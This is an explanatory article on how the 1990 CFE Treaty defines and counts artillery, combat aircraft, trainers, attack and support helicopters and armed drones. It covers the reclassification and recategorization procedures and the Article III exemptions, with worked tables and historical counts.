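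The lower threshold came from the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. OHR's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, the relevant annex, adopts the CFE definitions "with the additional understanding" that artillery begins at 75 mm, but does not explain why. The region's armies had many 82 mm mortars and Yugoslav-made 76 mm mountain guns, which a 100 mm threshold would have missed. The annex also temporarily banned imports of heavy weapons, defined to include mortars of 81 mm and above, so its drafters evidently regarded ordinary infantry mortars as a danger to the peace. The area was also much smaller than the CFE's, which stretched from the Atlantic to the Urals, and this made it easier to monitor the larger number of weapons counted per army.

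Counting small mortars did not necessarily force a state to give up more howitzers. If the parties failed to agree on limits, the Dayton annex would have capped the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia at 75 percent of its existing holdings. Suppose it had 2,000 pieces of at least 100 mm and another 1,500 between 75 and 100 mm. With a 100 mm threshold, the cap would have been 1,500, and it would have had to give up 500 of the larger pieces. With a 75 mm threshold, the cap would have been 2,625, and it could have kept all the larger pieces by giving up 875 of the smaller ones.

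| | Threshold of 100 mm | Threshold of 75 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Existing holdings that count | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Limit, at 75 percent | 1,500 | 2,625 |
| Pieces to remove | 500 | 875 |
| Fewest pieces of at least 100 mm among them | 500 | 0 |

Under the lower threshold, the state has to remove more weapons, but it can meet the whole requirement by removing only its smallest ones and keep all 2,000 larger pieces. A separate limit on the larger pieces would prevent this, though it would give governments another total to track.

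## Combat aircraft and trainers

The CFE Treaty's definition of a combat aircraft contains no numbers, unlike its definition of artillery, which contains one. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, a combat aircraft has fixed or variable-geometry wings (wings that can swing forward or back in flight) and is "armed and equipped to engage targets" with guided missiles, unguided rockets, bombs, guns, cannons "or other weapons of destruction". Its weight, range and bomb load make no difference. The definition excludes only primary trainers, the aircraft in which new pilots learn to fly.

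### What the definition covers

Because any type of weapon is enough to qualify an aircraft, the category includes aircraft of very different sizes. The Soviet Tu-22M, a bomber that can weigh more than 100 tonnes at takeoff, and the Italian MB-339, a two-seat jet of about six tonnes, each count as one combat aircraft. The White House analysis takes "other weapons of destruction" to include future weapons that fire no projectile, so a jet armed only with a laser would also count.

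The definition also covers any version of an armed aircraft that does another military job, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare (jamming enemy radar, for example). Without this rule, a state could have relabeled some of its fighters as reconnaissance aircraft and put the weapons back later. The RF-4, a reconnaissance version of the American F-4 fighter, carried cameras instead of a fighter's weapons, but it counted because the F-4 did. The American U-2 spy plane fell outside the definition because it had no armed version, although its photographs would have been just as useful to an army planning an offensive.

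The type rule has a similar effect, since every model or version of a listed combat aircraft counts. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 55 listed types in 1991. Four Soviet designs appear in both columns, so the list contains 51 different aircraft.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) does not list two Soviet bombers, the Tu-95 and the Tu-160. Both carried weapons, and some were based west of the Urals. Presumably the negotiators left them to the US-Soviet talks on strategic nuclear arms, which covered intercontinental bombers, but the wording of Article II does not exclude them.

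### Why aircraft were the hardest category

The negotiators came close to leaving aircraft out of the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Eastern states had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO, and the Soviet Union wanted the limits to preserve that lead. Soviet negotiators argued that NATO could build more aircraft if it wanted equal numbers. NATO wanted an equal ceiling low enough to force the Soviet Union to eliminate thousands of aircraft, which the Soviet High Command would not accept.

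The Eastern proposal to classify aircraft by mission would have narrowed the definition to exclude interceptors (fighters that shoot down incoming bombers) and trainers. This would have protected much of the Soviet force without any argument about the ceiling. The Soviet Union also wanted to exclude about 500 land-based aircraft that it had reassigned to its navy.

The Eastern argument about interceptors had some merit, since an aircraft like the Soviet Tu-128, built to patrol for distant bombers, was of little use against tanks. But many fighters can carry either air-to-air missiles or bombs, and even a pure interceptor can help an offensive by shooting down the defender's aircraft. Missions are also harder to verify than weapons. An inspector can see a missile rail under a wing, but a squadron's mission depends on its orders and training, which a state can change without altering the aircraft.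 NATO worried that exclusions based on mission would give the other side a legal way to keep aircraft out of the count.

In September 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told an interviewer that aircraft might have to wait for later talks. He met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in New York late that month, and by early October they had agreed that no single country could have more than 5,150 combat aircraft in the treaty area. The figure reflected what the Soviet High Command considered its minimum. The negotiators in Vienna approved it and then, on 15 October, five weeks before the signing, set the ceiling for each group of states at 6,800.

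The 5,150 limit was generous to the Soviet Union. A strict one-third share of the 13,600 aircraft allowed to both groups would have been 4,533, or 617 fewer. The limit left 1,650 of the Eastern group's 6,800 aircraft for its other five members, and the national levels SIPRI lists for them add up to that number. The Federation of American Scientists' account does not explain how the negotiators arrived at 6,800, but they may have added the allies' air forces to the Soviet figure. NATO's members set themselves levels totaling 6,662, which was 723 more than they had declared.

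NATO got most of what it wanted in the definition of combat aircraft. The list includes the Soviet Tu-128, Su-15 and MiG-31 interceptors. A separate political declaration covered the naval aircraft. Combat-capable trainers still counted, but the Soviet Union obtained a procedure for removing some of them from the count.

The Los Angeles Times' report on the signing, *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals*, printed an Arms Control Association estimate that Moscow would have to give up 3,040 aircraft. According to the states' own declarations, the whole Eastern group had to remove only 1,572. The estimate implies that the Soviet Union alone had about 8,190 aircraft, almost as many as the 8,372 that the entire group declared. The newspaper noted that the treaty did not limit some trainers, but the reclassification procedure cannot explain the difference between the estimate and the declarations,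 because the trainers it covered still counted at signature. Naval aircraft probably account for part of the difference.

### Primary trainers

The treaty distinguishes three kinds of trainer.

| Kind of trainer | What it is | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Primary trainer | An aircraft built for basic flying training, with few weapons or none | No, but states report it |
| Combat-capable trainer | In general, a version of a combat aircraft with a second cockpit | Yes |
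| Unarmed trainer | A combat-capable trainer of an eligible model that its owner has certified as unarmed | No, but states report it |

Article II excludes primary trainers from the combat aircraft category without defining them. The list of primary trainers in the Protocol on Existing Types begins with what the American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' site calls a "working definition". The definition covers aircraft designed and constructed for primary flying training, which may have only the limited armament needed for basic practice in delivering weapons. There is no maximum number of bombs or guns, so a doubtful case depends mainly on whether the aircraft is on the list.

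That list names 16 different aircraft, some of them close relatives of aircraft on the combat list.

| Primary trainer | Close relative on the combat aircraft list |
|---|---|
| L-39 (Czechoslovakia) | None |
| Hawk (United Kingdom) | None |
| Alpha Jet E (France) | Alpha Jet A (Germany) |
| MB-326 (Italy) | MB-339 (Italy) |
| T-38 (United States) | F-5 (United States) |

The L-39's entry does not distinguish between versions, although the manufacturer also built a light attack version with a gun and more weapon hardpoints.

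The Hawk is on the list but fits the working definition imperfectly. The Royal Air Force had equipped dozens of its Hawks to carry Sidewinder air-to-air missiles so that instructors could help defend Britain in a war. That role goes beyond basic weapons practice, but the entry covers the "Hawk" without qualification and so includes these aircraft. The status of a later fighter version would have been more doubtful, because the Protocol has no type rule for primary trainers. The manufacturer developed a single-seat fighter, the Hawk 200, for export. If a European air force had bought it, the other parties could have argued that it was not designed for primary training.

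The Alpha Jet is the clearest case of the parties splitting one aircraft between two lists. According to Military Periscope's *Alpha Jet attack aircraft*, Germany used its version, the A, only for close air support, while France used the E for training. The two differ only in their onboard electronics and nose shape, and export versions combined both roles. Here the parties came close to the Eastern idea of classifying aircraft by mission. However, using a German Alpha Jet for training did not remove it from the count. Portugal acquired 50 of them in the 1990s and used some for training, but they were still Alpha Jet As, which the reclassification procedure did not cover.

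Some of the classifications look arbitrary. In 1990 the aerobatic display teams of Britain, France and Italy flew the Hawk, the Alpha Jet E and the MB-339 respectively, but only the Italian team's jets counted as combat aircraft.

### Combat-capable trainers and the closed list

After basic training, pilots learn to fly a particular fighter in a version with a second cockpit for an instructor. Under the type rule, this version counts like any other version of the fighter, even if the air force does not intend to use it in combat.

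The Soviet Union had many such aircraft, and the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification let their owners remove some of them from the count. The text, published online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (1990), applies to seven Soviet-built models:

- the MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U and MiG-25U
- the Su-15U and Su-17U
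- the UIL-28, a trainer version of the Il-28 bomber

The treaty does not define a combat-capable trainer. According to the American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the negotiators generally agreed to consider two-seat versions of single-seat aircraft, then bargained over which ones to list. The resulting list omits the two-seat versions of the MiG-29 and Su-27, the most modern Soviet fighters. It also omits the two-seat Su-22 that Poland flew, although the Su-22 was an export version of the Su-17. On a literal reading, Poland had to keep counting its two-seat Su-22s.

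The list is "final and not subject to revision", so no state could later add a newer trainer. Each state could reclassify no more than 550 aircraft, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. Neither the Protocol nor the American analysis gives a reason for the separate limit on the MiG-25U.

States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to reclassify aircraft, the same period as for other reductions. By the time the treaty entered into force, each state had to notify the others how many aircraft of each model it intended to reclassify. Each aircraft counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner had certified it as unarmed.

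Reclassifying trainers also allowed a state to keep more of its other combat aircraft. For example, a state with a maximum level of 850 might have 1,000 combat aircraft, including 100 eligible trainers, and want to keep flying all the trainers.

| | Without reclassification | With reclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that count at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trainers reclassified | 0 | 100 |
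| Aircraft to remove by other means | 150 | 50 |
| Aircraft that count at the end | 850 | 850 |
| Trainers among them | 100 | 0 |
| Other combat aircraft among them | 750 | 850 |
| Unarmed trainers outside the count | 0 | 100 |

In the second column, the state keeps 100 more fighters or bombers, because each trainer removed from the count allows it to keep one more of them. At the cap of 550, a single state could have reclassified the equivalent of 35 percent of the Eastern group's liability of 1,572 aircraft.

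### Disarming a trainer

An aircraft with any component that the Protocol prohibits had to undergo "total disarming" and then certification, while an aircraft with none needed only certification. The American analysis describes the second route as intended for trainers that had never been armed, but the Protocol's wording is broader because it depends on the aircraft's current components, not its history. A state could perhaps have stripped a trainer of the prohibited components on its own initiative and then presented it for certification alone.

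Total disarming meant removing four groups of components:

- **Attachments for weapons**, such as special hardpoints (the reinforced points where weapons hang), launching devices and mounting areas.
- **Weapon controls**, including the units and panels that a pilot uses to select, arm and fire or launch weapons.
- **Aiming and guidance equipment**, unless it is an integral part of the navigation and flight control systems.
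- **Electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment**, including its antennas.

The last group matters even for an aircraft that no longer has weapons, because the definition of combat aircraft includes reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions of armed types. A state that removed only the bombs and guns could have been left with an aircraft that still met the definition.

Workshops could not remove hardpoints that form part of the aircraft's structure. If a special hardpoint was built in, the state had to make it unusable for weapons. A general-purpose hardpoint, which might also hold a fuel tank, could stay, but the state had to disable any parts of it designed only for the prohibited systems. The state also had to remove the electrical wiring for those systems or, if that was not technically practicable, cut out sections of it in accessible areas.

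The exception for navigation equipment was somewhat open to interpretation. If a computer helped the pilot both to navigate and to aim bombs, a state could claim that it was integral to navigation and leave it in place. The pilot could not have used it to drop bombs without weapon controls, wiring or attachments, but rearming the aircraft would have meant reinstalling less equipment.

Each state could choose its own technical methods, but it had to explain them to the other parties at least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model. It sent a diagram of the weapon, reconnaissance and electronic-warfare systems, a description of the process with a list of the parts to be removed, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal. Mechanics must already have removed the part from at least one aircraft to take the second photograph, so the notice period evidently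 allowed some trial work.

According to the American analysis, this material helped other states judge whether the planned work was adequate and made later inspections easier. Inspectors could attend the certification but had no right to watch the disarming that preceded it. A state using certification alone had to send the same material the first time, based on an armed version of the same aircraft. Inspectors therefore knew what should be absent from a trainer, even if that trainer had never had it.

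Disarming a trainer was harder to undo than converting an MT-LB into a look-alike. To rearm one, mechanics would have had to refit panels, launchers, sights and wiring, then test the whole system. But the Protocol did not require states to destroy the parts they removed, and the airframe and engine stayed in flying condition. An air force with stored components and enough time could have rearmed the aircraft. States had to keep reporting their unarmed trainers and accept inspections of them, which made rearming them in secret riskier.

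### Why NATO did not use the procedure

All seven eligible models came from the Eastern group. According to the American analysis, NATO's members chose not to use the procedure because they generally trained combat pilots in two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16. These could also fight, and NATO's governments considered them too valuable to disarm. The Eastern trainers on the list were versions of older aircraft with limited combat capability.

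NATO also had less to gain, because its members together had 861 fewer combat aircraft than the treaty allowed their group, so most didn't need to make room under their limits. Germany was probably an exception. It had 1,040 combat aircraft in July 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and SIPRI gives its maximum level as 900. It may also have inherited eligible trainers from East Germany. But Germany was retiring most of its Soviet-built aircraft, and a disarmed MiG-21U is useful only to an air force that still trains MiG-21 pilots.

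### How many aircraft states reclassified

Published totals of combat aircraft do not show how many trainers each state reclassified. The Federation of American Scientists' comparison of holdings gives combat aircraft figures for July 1992 and November 1995. An aircraft that left the count between those dates might have been scrapped, moved out of the treaty area, transferred to another state or reclassified.

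The cap of 550 does set an upper limit.

| State | July 1992 | November 1995 | Fall | Most of the fall that reclassification could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,624 | 2,986 | 1,638 | 550 |
| Ukraine | 1,648 | 1,008 | 640 | 550 |
| Romania | 508 | 373 | 135 | 135 |

At least 1,088 Russian aircraft and 90 Ukrainian ones must therefore have left the count in some other way. The true number of reclassified trainers may be far below the limits in the last column. The Federation of American Scientists warns that economic and political upheaval caused many of the reductions in this period. For example, Russia retired the Su-15 and the Su-17 in the 1990s and had little reason to disarm trainers for aircraft it no longer flew. The procedure that helped settle the dispute over trainers in 1990 may have mattered much less than either side expected.

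### Armed drones

The definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a crew. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the American MQ-9 Reaper are fixed-wing drones that attack targets with guided weapons, so both meet the definition as written. No drone is on the 1990 list of combat aircraft, but an unlisted aircraft still counts if it meets the definition. The State Department's report to the Senate, part of the White House documents, also says the limits apply to combat aircraft developed in the future.

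The treaty's rules on reductions give a state only a weak argument for excluding its drones. The rules allow states to meet part of their liability by converting combat aircraft into target drones, which suggests that the negotiators thought of pilotless aircraft as targets. But a converted aircraft leaves the count because it is no longer a weapon, whereas an armed Reaper, though also pilotless, does the same job as a light attack aircraft.

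If armed drones count as combat aircraft, the rule on versions also covers some unarmed drones. Italy flew unarmed Reapers for reconnaissance. Read literally, the rule would count these as combat aircraft, as it did the RF-4, because they are versions of an armed type. The larger RQ-4 Global Hawk has no armed version and would fall outside the definition, like the U-2.

One-way attack drones are harder to classify. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 has wings and an engine, carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target. It could be an aircraft that engages targets with a weapon of destruction, or the weapon itself. The second reading seems better, since cruise missiles also have wings and engines and the negotiators did not list any as combat aircraft. But some drones can search for a target and either crash into it, as a missile would, or return and land, as an aircraft would,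 if they find nothing.

| Drone | Why it is or is not a combat aircraft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| TB2, armed Reaper | Fixed wings and reusable; carries weapons | Counts |
| Unarmed Reaper | Version of an armed type | Counts on a literal reading |
| Global Hawk | No armed version | Does not count |
| Shahed-136 | Destroys itself in the attack, like a missile | Probably does not count |
| One-way drone that can also return and land | Shares features of both aircraft and missiles | Unclear |
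| Armed quadcopter | Rotors instead of wings | Depends on the helicopter definitions |

The choice would matter because of the numbers involved. Russia has launched hundreds of one-way drones at Ukraine in a single night. At 500 a night, it would launch 5,150, the treaty's limit on combat aircraft for any one state, in less than two weeks. A limit designed for aircraft that last decades would make little sense for weapons that factories replace every month.

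The Joint Consultative Group could have decided by consensus whether a drone is a combat aircraft. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reported Russia's withdrawal and NATO's response, after which the parties are unlikely ever to agree.

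## Attack helicopters and support helicopters

The CFE Treaty classifies helicopters mainly by the weapons they can use. Helicopters that can fire guided missiles count toward the ceiling of 2,000 attack helicopters for each group of states, while those that carry only guns and unguided rockets are usually not limited in number.

The same type of helicopter may carry missiles in one squadron and cargo in another, so the parties needed rules for individual helicopters as well as for types. Article II defines the categories, and the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization) sets out the rules for applying them.

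### The categories

In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, a combat helicopter is a rotary-wing aircraft that either has weapons and the equipment to engage targets or has equipment for "other military functions". The categories branch as follows:

- Combat helicopters
  - Attack helicopters, which can use guided weapons and count toward the ceiling
    - Specialized attack helicopters, whose main design purpose is to use guided weapons, such as the American AH-64 Apache and the Soviet Mi-24
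    - Multi-purpose attack helicopters, which have several military functions and can also use guided weapons, such as the British Lynx
  - Combat support helicopters, which are all the other combat helicopters and do not count
- Unarmed transport helicopters, which are outside the combat category and do not count

Carrying soldiers is a military function, so without a separate category for unarmed transport helicopters, every army transport would count as a combat helicopter. The Protocol on Existing Types describes unarmed transports as "not equipped for the employment of weapons". A helicopter that jams enemy radar is a combat support helicopter even if it has no weapons, because jamming is not transport.

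Eleven types, including the Chinook and the Puma, are on both the support list and the transport list. If an army mounts a machine gun in a Chinook's door, the helicopter presumably becomes a support helicopter. Neither category has a ceiling, so the treaty needs no conversion procedure between them.

### Guided weapons and the systems that aim them

An attack helicopter must be equipped to use guided weapons against armor, other ground targets or aircraft, and must have "an integrated fire control and aiming system for these weapons". Such a system connects the crew's sight and controls to the weapon so that the crew can aim it, launch it and, with some missiles, steer it to the target.

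The treaty does not explain why it uses guided weapons to distinguish attack helicopters from combat support helicopters. A likely reason is that a guided missile lets a helicopter hit a single tank from several kilometers away, whereas unguided rockets scatter around the aiming point. The definition of a combat support helicopter accordingly allows "self-defence and area suppression weapons", such as guns, cannons, unguided rockets, bombs and cluster bombs.

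A helicopter with two guided missiles counts as an attack helicopter even though it may have less firepower than one with a hundred unguided rockets, which does not count. The definition includes air-to-air guided weapons, so even missiles carried for self-defense can bring a helicopter into the count. A scout helicopter with two small heat-seeking missiles and a system to aim them would be an attack helicopter, even if its crew used them only to drive off other helicopters.

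Article II and the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization differ slightly on how much equipment makes a helicopter an attack helicopter. Article II requires both the ability to use guided weapons and the aiming system. The Protocol lists the components involved, and a state that has both attack and support versions of a type must declare a helicopter as an attack helicopter if it has any of these components. A Mi-8, a Soviet transport helicopter that some armies fitted with missiles, would therefore count in such a state if it had missile launchers but no sight.

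The difference could have mattered for the American OH-58D, a scout helicopter from the Kiowa family. Early versions had a laser sight above the rotor that could mark a target for another helicopter's missile. They carried no missiles themselves, so they would not have met the definition in Article II. But another state could have argued that the sight was an aiming system for guided weapons, and so one of the components in the Protocol.

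These definitions do not mention a crew, so they also cover armed quadcopters. On a literal reading, a quadcopter that drops unguided grenades would be a combat support helicopter, which states must report but can have in any number. A quadcopter with guided missiles and a system to aim them would count as an attack helicopter, as an Apache does.

### Specialized types and the Mi-24

Every model and version of a specialized attack helicopter type counts toward the treaty's limit on attack helicopters, and a state cannot recategorize any of them. The 1990 list has only four such types: the Apache, the AH-1 Cobra, the Italian A-129 Mangusta and the Mi-24. An Apache would still count if an army removed its missile launchers and sights. To remove it from the count as a reduction, the army would have to stop flying it permanently.

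Neither the Protocol nor the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*, an American commentary, gives a reason for the ban. It may reflect how useful a helicopter is once disarmed. A Lynx without missiles can still carry soldiers or cargo. An Apache has two seats and no cabin, so if an army kept a large fleet of disarmed Apaches, other states would probably suspect it of planning to rearm them.

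The Mi-24 is less clear-cut because it has a cabin for about eight soldiers. Under the definitions alone, the Soviet Union could have argued that it was a multi-purpose helicopter. But the Mi-24 was on the specialized list, so Moscow could not exclude Mi-24s from the count by removing their missiles.

The one exception allowed the Soviet Union to exclude a combined total of up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters if they had equipment for reconnaissance, for spotting targets, or for taking chemical, biological or radiological samples. The American analysis describes this as, in effect, a special counting rule. Any further Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks counted as specialized attack helicopters "regardless of how they are equipped". If the Soviet Union had 130 of them, 30 would have counted, even if all 130 were equipped only for taking samples.

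The treaty was stricter about aeroplanes than about helicopters, since it counted a reconnaissance version of a fighter like the fighter itself. The Mi-24 exception was small. It allowed only the Soviet Union to have up to 100 machines beyond the limit of 1,500 attack helicopters for any one state, and the Soviet Union still had to report them and let inspectors look inside.

### Types on two lists

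Seven entries appear on both the multi-purpose attack list and the combat support list, with small differences in naming: the A-109 Hirundo, Alouette III, BO-105, IAR-316, Kiowa, Mi-8/Mi-17 and Wessex. Armies used these types in different ways. Germany's BO-105, for example, had an anti-tank version, the PAH-1, and another for observation and liaison. Putting the whole type on the attack list would have required Germany to count its liaison helicopters, while putting it only on the support list would have left the anti-tank version outside the ceiling.

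The type rule for multi-purpose helicopters therefore gives way to two special rules:

- A state with both attack and support versions of a type must declare as attack helicopters all those with any of the guided-weapon components. It may declare the rest as support helicopters.
- A state with only support versions of a type may declare them all as support helicopters, provided that the type is on both lists.

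According to the American analysis, "categorize" in these rules means "declare". A state assigned each Mi-8 to a category through the data it sent to the other parties. The criteria also apply to new types and versions.

A state may declare a helicopter as an attack helicopter even if it has no guided-weapon capability. If an air force has 60 Mi-8s and 15 of them have missile equipment, it must declare those 15 as attack helicopters and may also declare any of the other 45. Declaring extra helicopters uses up the state's own allowance and does not threaten other states, whereas declaring fewer than 15 would leave some attack helicopters uncounted.

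The table applies the rules to some individual helicopters. The 1990 lists come from the treaty, and the details of equipment from general knowledge.

| Helicopter | 1990 list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache without its missiles | Specialized attack | Counts |
| Mi-8 with anti-tank missiles | Multi-purpose attack and support | Counts |
| Mi-8 with only unguided rockets | Multi-purpose attack and support | Owner may declare it as support |
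| Gazelle without missiles | Multi-purpose attack only | Counts under the type rule, unless its owner can use one of the exceptions |
| Chinook with a door gun | Support and transport | Support; does not count |
| Mi-26, a heavy transport without weapons | Transport only | Does not count |

### Converting a Mi-8

A state could use recategorization to move a multi-purpose helicopter it had declared as an attack helicopter to the support category. If the helicopter had any guided-weapon components, the state had to convert it before certification; otherwise, certification was enough.

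East Germany's Mi-8TB was a likely candidate for conversion. It could carry six Malyutka anti-tank missiles, which a crew member steered by joystick through a wire that unrolled behind each missile. It also had a heavy machine gun in the nose and room for six pods holding a total of 192 unguided rockets.

As with trainers, a state had to send the other parties a diagram, description and photographs at least 42 days before converting its first Mi-8. A state that declared both attack and support Mi-8s instead had to send this material when the treaty entered into force. Inspectors could then use the photographs to check Mi-8s that had always been support helicopters.

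The mechanics would then work through the helicopter as follows.

| Part of the Mi-8TB | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Missile launch rails | Mechanics remove them |
| Missile sight, joystick controls and their wiring | Mechanics remove them |
| Any missile-only hardpoint that is built into the airframe | Mechanics make it unusable for guided weapons |
| Missile-only fittings on a general-purpose hardpoint | Mechanics make them unusable for guided weapons |
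| Rocket pods and the hardpoints that hold them | May stay |
| Machine gun and bombs | May stay |
| Cabin, engines and flight instruments | May stay |

According to the American analysis, conversion was not meant to produce an unarmed helicopter. A converted Mi-8TB would lose its six missiles, making it much less useful against tanks, but it could still fire 192 rockets at infantry or trucks.

A sight that aims both missiles and unguided rockets is harder to classify. The Protocol requires the removal of "all" integrated aiming systems for guided weapons and makes no exception for those with a second use, though an owner might argue that the sight is a rocket sight and could stay. The rules for trainer aircraft do contain an exception, which lets an owner keep aiming equipment that is integral to navigation and flight control.

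The helicopter also had to have its original manufacturer's serial number permanently stamped into a main structural part of the airframe. According to the American analysis, this was meant to make inspection and verification easier. A stamped number stays with the helicopter, whereas a painted number is easy to change and mechanics can move a metal plate to another helicopter. After certification, the owner reported the serial numbers to the other parties. If inspectors later found a Mi-8 with missile rails, they could use its number to check whether its owner had certified it as a support helicopter. The number also made it difficult to present one disarmed helicopter twice and claim two reductions.

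Recategorization was much more permissive than the reclassification of trainers.

| | Trainer aircraft | Multi-purpose attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible types | Seven models on a closed list | Any multi-purpose type, including new ones |
| Cap for each state | 550 | None |
| Deadline in the Protocol | 40 months after entry into force | None |
| Weapons the owner must give up | All | Guided weapons only |
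| Reconnaissance and electronic-warfare equipment | Must go | May stay |

The parties treated disarmed trainers as an exception, and these aircraft had to be incapable of fighting. Support helicopters, however, were an ordinary military category with its own definition, so a converted helicopter only had to meet the same standard as others in that category.

### The British Gazelles

The Gazelle is a light helicopter that several European armies flew. French Gazelles could carry HOT anti-tank missiles. The British Army used its Gazelles without missiles, mainly for observation, liaison and training. The 1990 lists include the Gazelle only as a multi-purpose attack helicopter.

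The Ministry of Defence reported that the number of Gazelle "attack helicopters" in Britain's count rose from 24 to 45 between January 2016 and January 2017. This was the main reason Britain's total of attack helicopters rose by 20 percent. The glossary in the same publication follows the treaty in defining an attack helicopter as one equipped to use guided weapons. A reader who applied that definition to the count would conclude that Britain had acquired 21 more missile-armed helicopters in a year, when the Gazelle was already over 40 years old.

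The treaty's rules probably explain the label. Under the type rule, every version of the Gazelle is a multi-purpose attack helicopter. A state with only support versions could declare them as support helicopters if the type was on both lists, but the Gazelle was on only one. The other exception applies to states with both attack and support versions. Read literally, it might have let France declare its missile-free Gazelles as support helicopters, but it would not have applied to Britain if none of its Gazelles had missiles.

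Britain could still have recategorized them by certification alone, since there was nothing to remove, but it had little reason to. The number of its attack helicopters had fallen by 48 percent since 2007, so it was probably well below its limit, and a lower count would have brought no benefit.

As with the Mastiffs, the ministry gave no reason for the rise. The rise does not necessarily mean that Britain bought, armed or used more Gazelles. The count of 45 was still 64 percent lower than in 2007, which implies about 125 Gazelles that year. Other changes in the British figures had administrative causes. According to the Ministry of Defence (2014), the count of Puma support helicopters halved from 44 to 22 because they had gone out of service for an upgrade. The count of Merlins fell from 28 to 17 because the Royal Navy was taking them over, which put them outside the scope of the figures.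 Gazelles could have entered the count for similar reasons.

The declared category therefore shows only how the treaty counts a helicopter. The Apache's category matches its actual use, but the category of a light helicopter like the Gazelle may reflect what another country's version could do. The same publication also describes 2 percent of Britain's 620 declared aircraft and helicopters, or about a dozen, as obsolete and non-operational.

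The classification of the Wildcat, which the British Army bought to replace the Lynx, depended on what counts as a "version" of a helicopter. The ministry reported 16 Wildcats and a fall in Lynxes from 63 in 2010 to 34. The Wildcat was developed from the Lynx but has a different engine and largely new parts. If it was a version of the Lynx, it counted as an attack helicopter under the type rule. If it was a new type, its category depended on whether it could use guided weapons, and the army's Wildcats did not carry anti-tank missiles at that time.

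### How many helicopters states recategorized

No reliable public figure exists for the number of recategorized helicopters. The treaty required states to notify one another of each one, but not to publish the notifications. As with trainers, the number cannot be calculated from national totals, because helicopters also left the count in other ways.

The number was probably small, because few states needed the procedure. At signature, NATO's members were 264 attack helicopters below their ceiling and the Eastern group was 299 below, so neither group as a whole had to eliminate any. The United States later had 341 attack helicopters in the area, below its maximum level of 518.

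An individual state could still have exceeded its own limit, but the Soviet Union would have been over the single-state limit of 1,500 by at most 201, even if all 1,701 Eastern helicopters had been Soviet. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors divided that allowance, and any state that inherited more helicopters than its share had to reduce its holdings. Recategorization could help only with types such as the Mi-8, and the Mi-24, the main Soviet attack helicopter, was not eligible.

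States could more simply list a Mi-8 without guided-weapon components as a support helicopter in their first declaration, which kept it out of the count without recategorization. The two lists may therefore have kept far more helicopters out of the count than conversion did.

### How easily an army could undo the conversion

For most weapons, the treaty required reductions that would "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". A state that destroyed an attack helicopter had to present at least the complete fuselage, including the transmission mounting area, at a reduction site. The standard for recategorization was much lower. The helicopter remained in military use and only had to be incapable of using guided weapons when its owner certified it.

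As with trainers, an army could keep the parts it had removed and reinstall them later. Mechanics would have to bolt the launch rails back on, reinstall the sight and controls, run new wiring through the airframe, repair any disabled hardpoints and test the system. For an old missile like the Malyutka, with its simple sight and joystick, a well-equipped workshop might do this in days. A modern missile with a stabilized sight and a laser would probably take longer. The army would also need missiles and crews trained to use them.

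Inspectors could look for signs of such work by examining the inside of support helicopters of any type eligible for recategorization, either while inspecting a declared site or during a challenge inspection elsewhere. New wiring or a sight in the cockpit would be hard to explain. As with the MT-LB, though, an army could have left the work until shortly before an attack.

An army could install missile launchers and sights in Mi-8s that had never had them, as well as in converted helicopters, and the treaty did not limit the number of these Mi-8s. An army planning to break the treaty would therefore have had little need to convert attack helicopters and rearm them later. It could have kept the launchers and sights in a warehouse and truthfully declared its Mi-8s as support helicopters until it needed to arm them.

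## Exemptions that depend on who holds the equipment

The definitions and lists establish a weapon's type, but under Article III of the CFE Treaty, whether it counts toward the treaty's limits can also depend on who holds it and why. A BTR-80 personnel carrier in an army regiment counts, but an identical one does not if it belongs to the border guards, stands in a museum or is awaiting shipment to a foreign buyer.

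### The seven exceptions

Under Article III, every tank, armored combat vehicle, artillery piece, combat aircraft and attack helicopter in the area of application counts if it meets the definitions in Article II, unless one of seven exceptions applies.

| Exception | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker is still building the weapon or testing it as part of production |
| Research and development | The holder uses it for nothing else |
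| Historical collections | It belongs to one |
| Disposal | The armed forces have decommissioned it and it is awaiting disposal |
| Export | It is awaiting export, or refurbishment for export, and is in the area only temporarily |
| Internal security | An internal security organization holds it, and it is an armored combat vehicle or a multi-purpose attack helicopter |
| Transit | It crosses the area between two places outside it, within seven days |

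Most of these exemptions concern what the holder is doing with the weapon. According to *Article IX*, the American analysis of the decommissioning rules, the disposal exception, for example, makes it easier for an army at its limit to modernize. The army can take an old tank out of service and bring in a new one before scrapping the old one.

A weapon held for export could be hard to tell from one that an army was keeping. The treaty therefore requires states to hold such weapons away from their declared military sites, or at no more than ten of those sites, where inspectors must be able to distinguish them from weapons that count toward the treaty's limits.

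Other parts of the treaty add a few exceptions for weapons that had left ordinary military use before signature. Tanks on static display or used as ground targets did not count, nor did aircraft used only for ground instruction.

### Normal practices

A state's use of the seven exceptions must be consistent with its "normal practices". *Article III*, the American analysis of the counting rules, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 research tanks for years before signing the treaty. If it then claimed 500, the other parties could object that this was not its normal practice, even if engineers were using all 500 for research.

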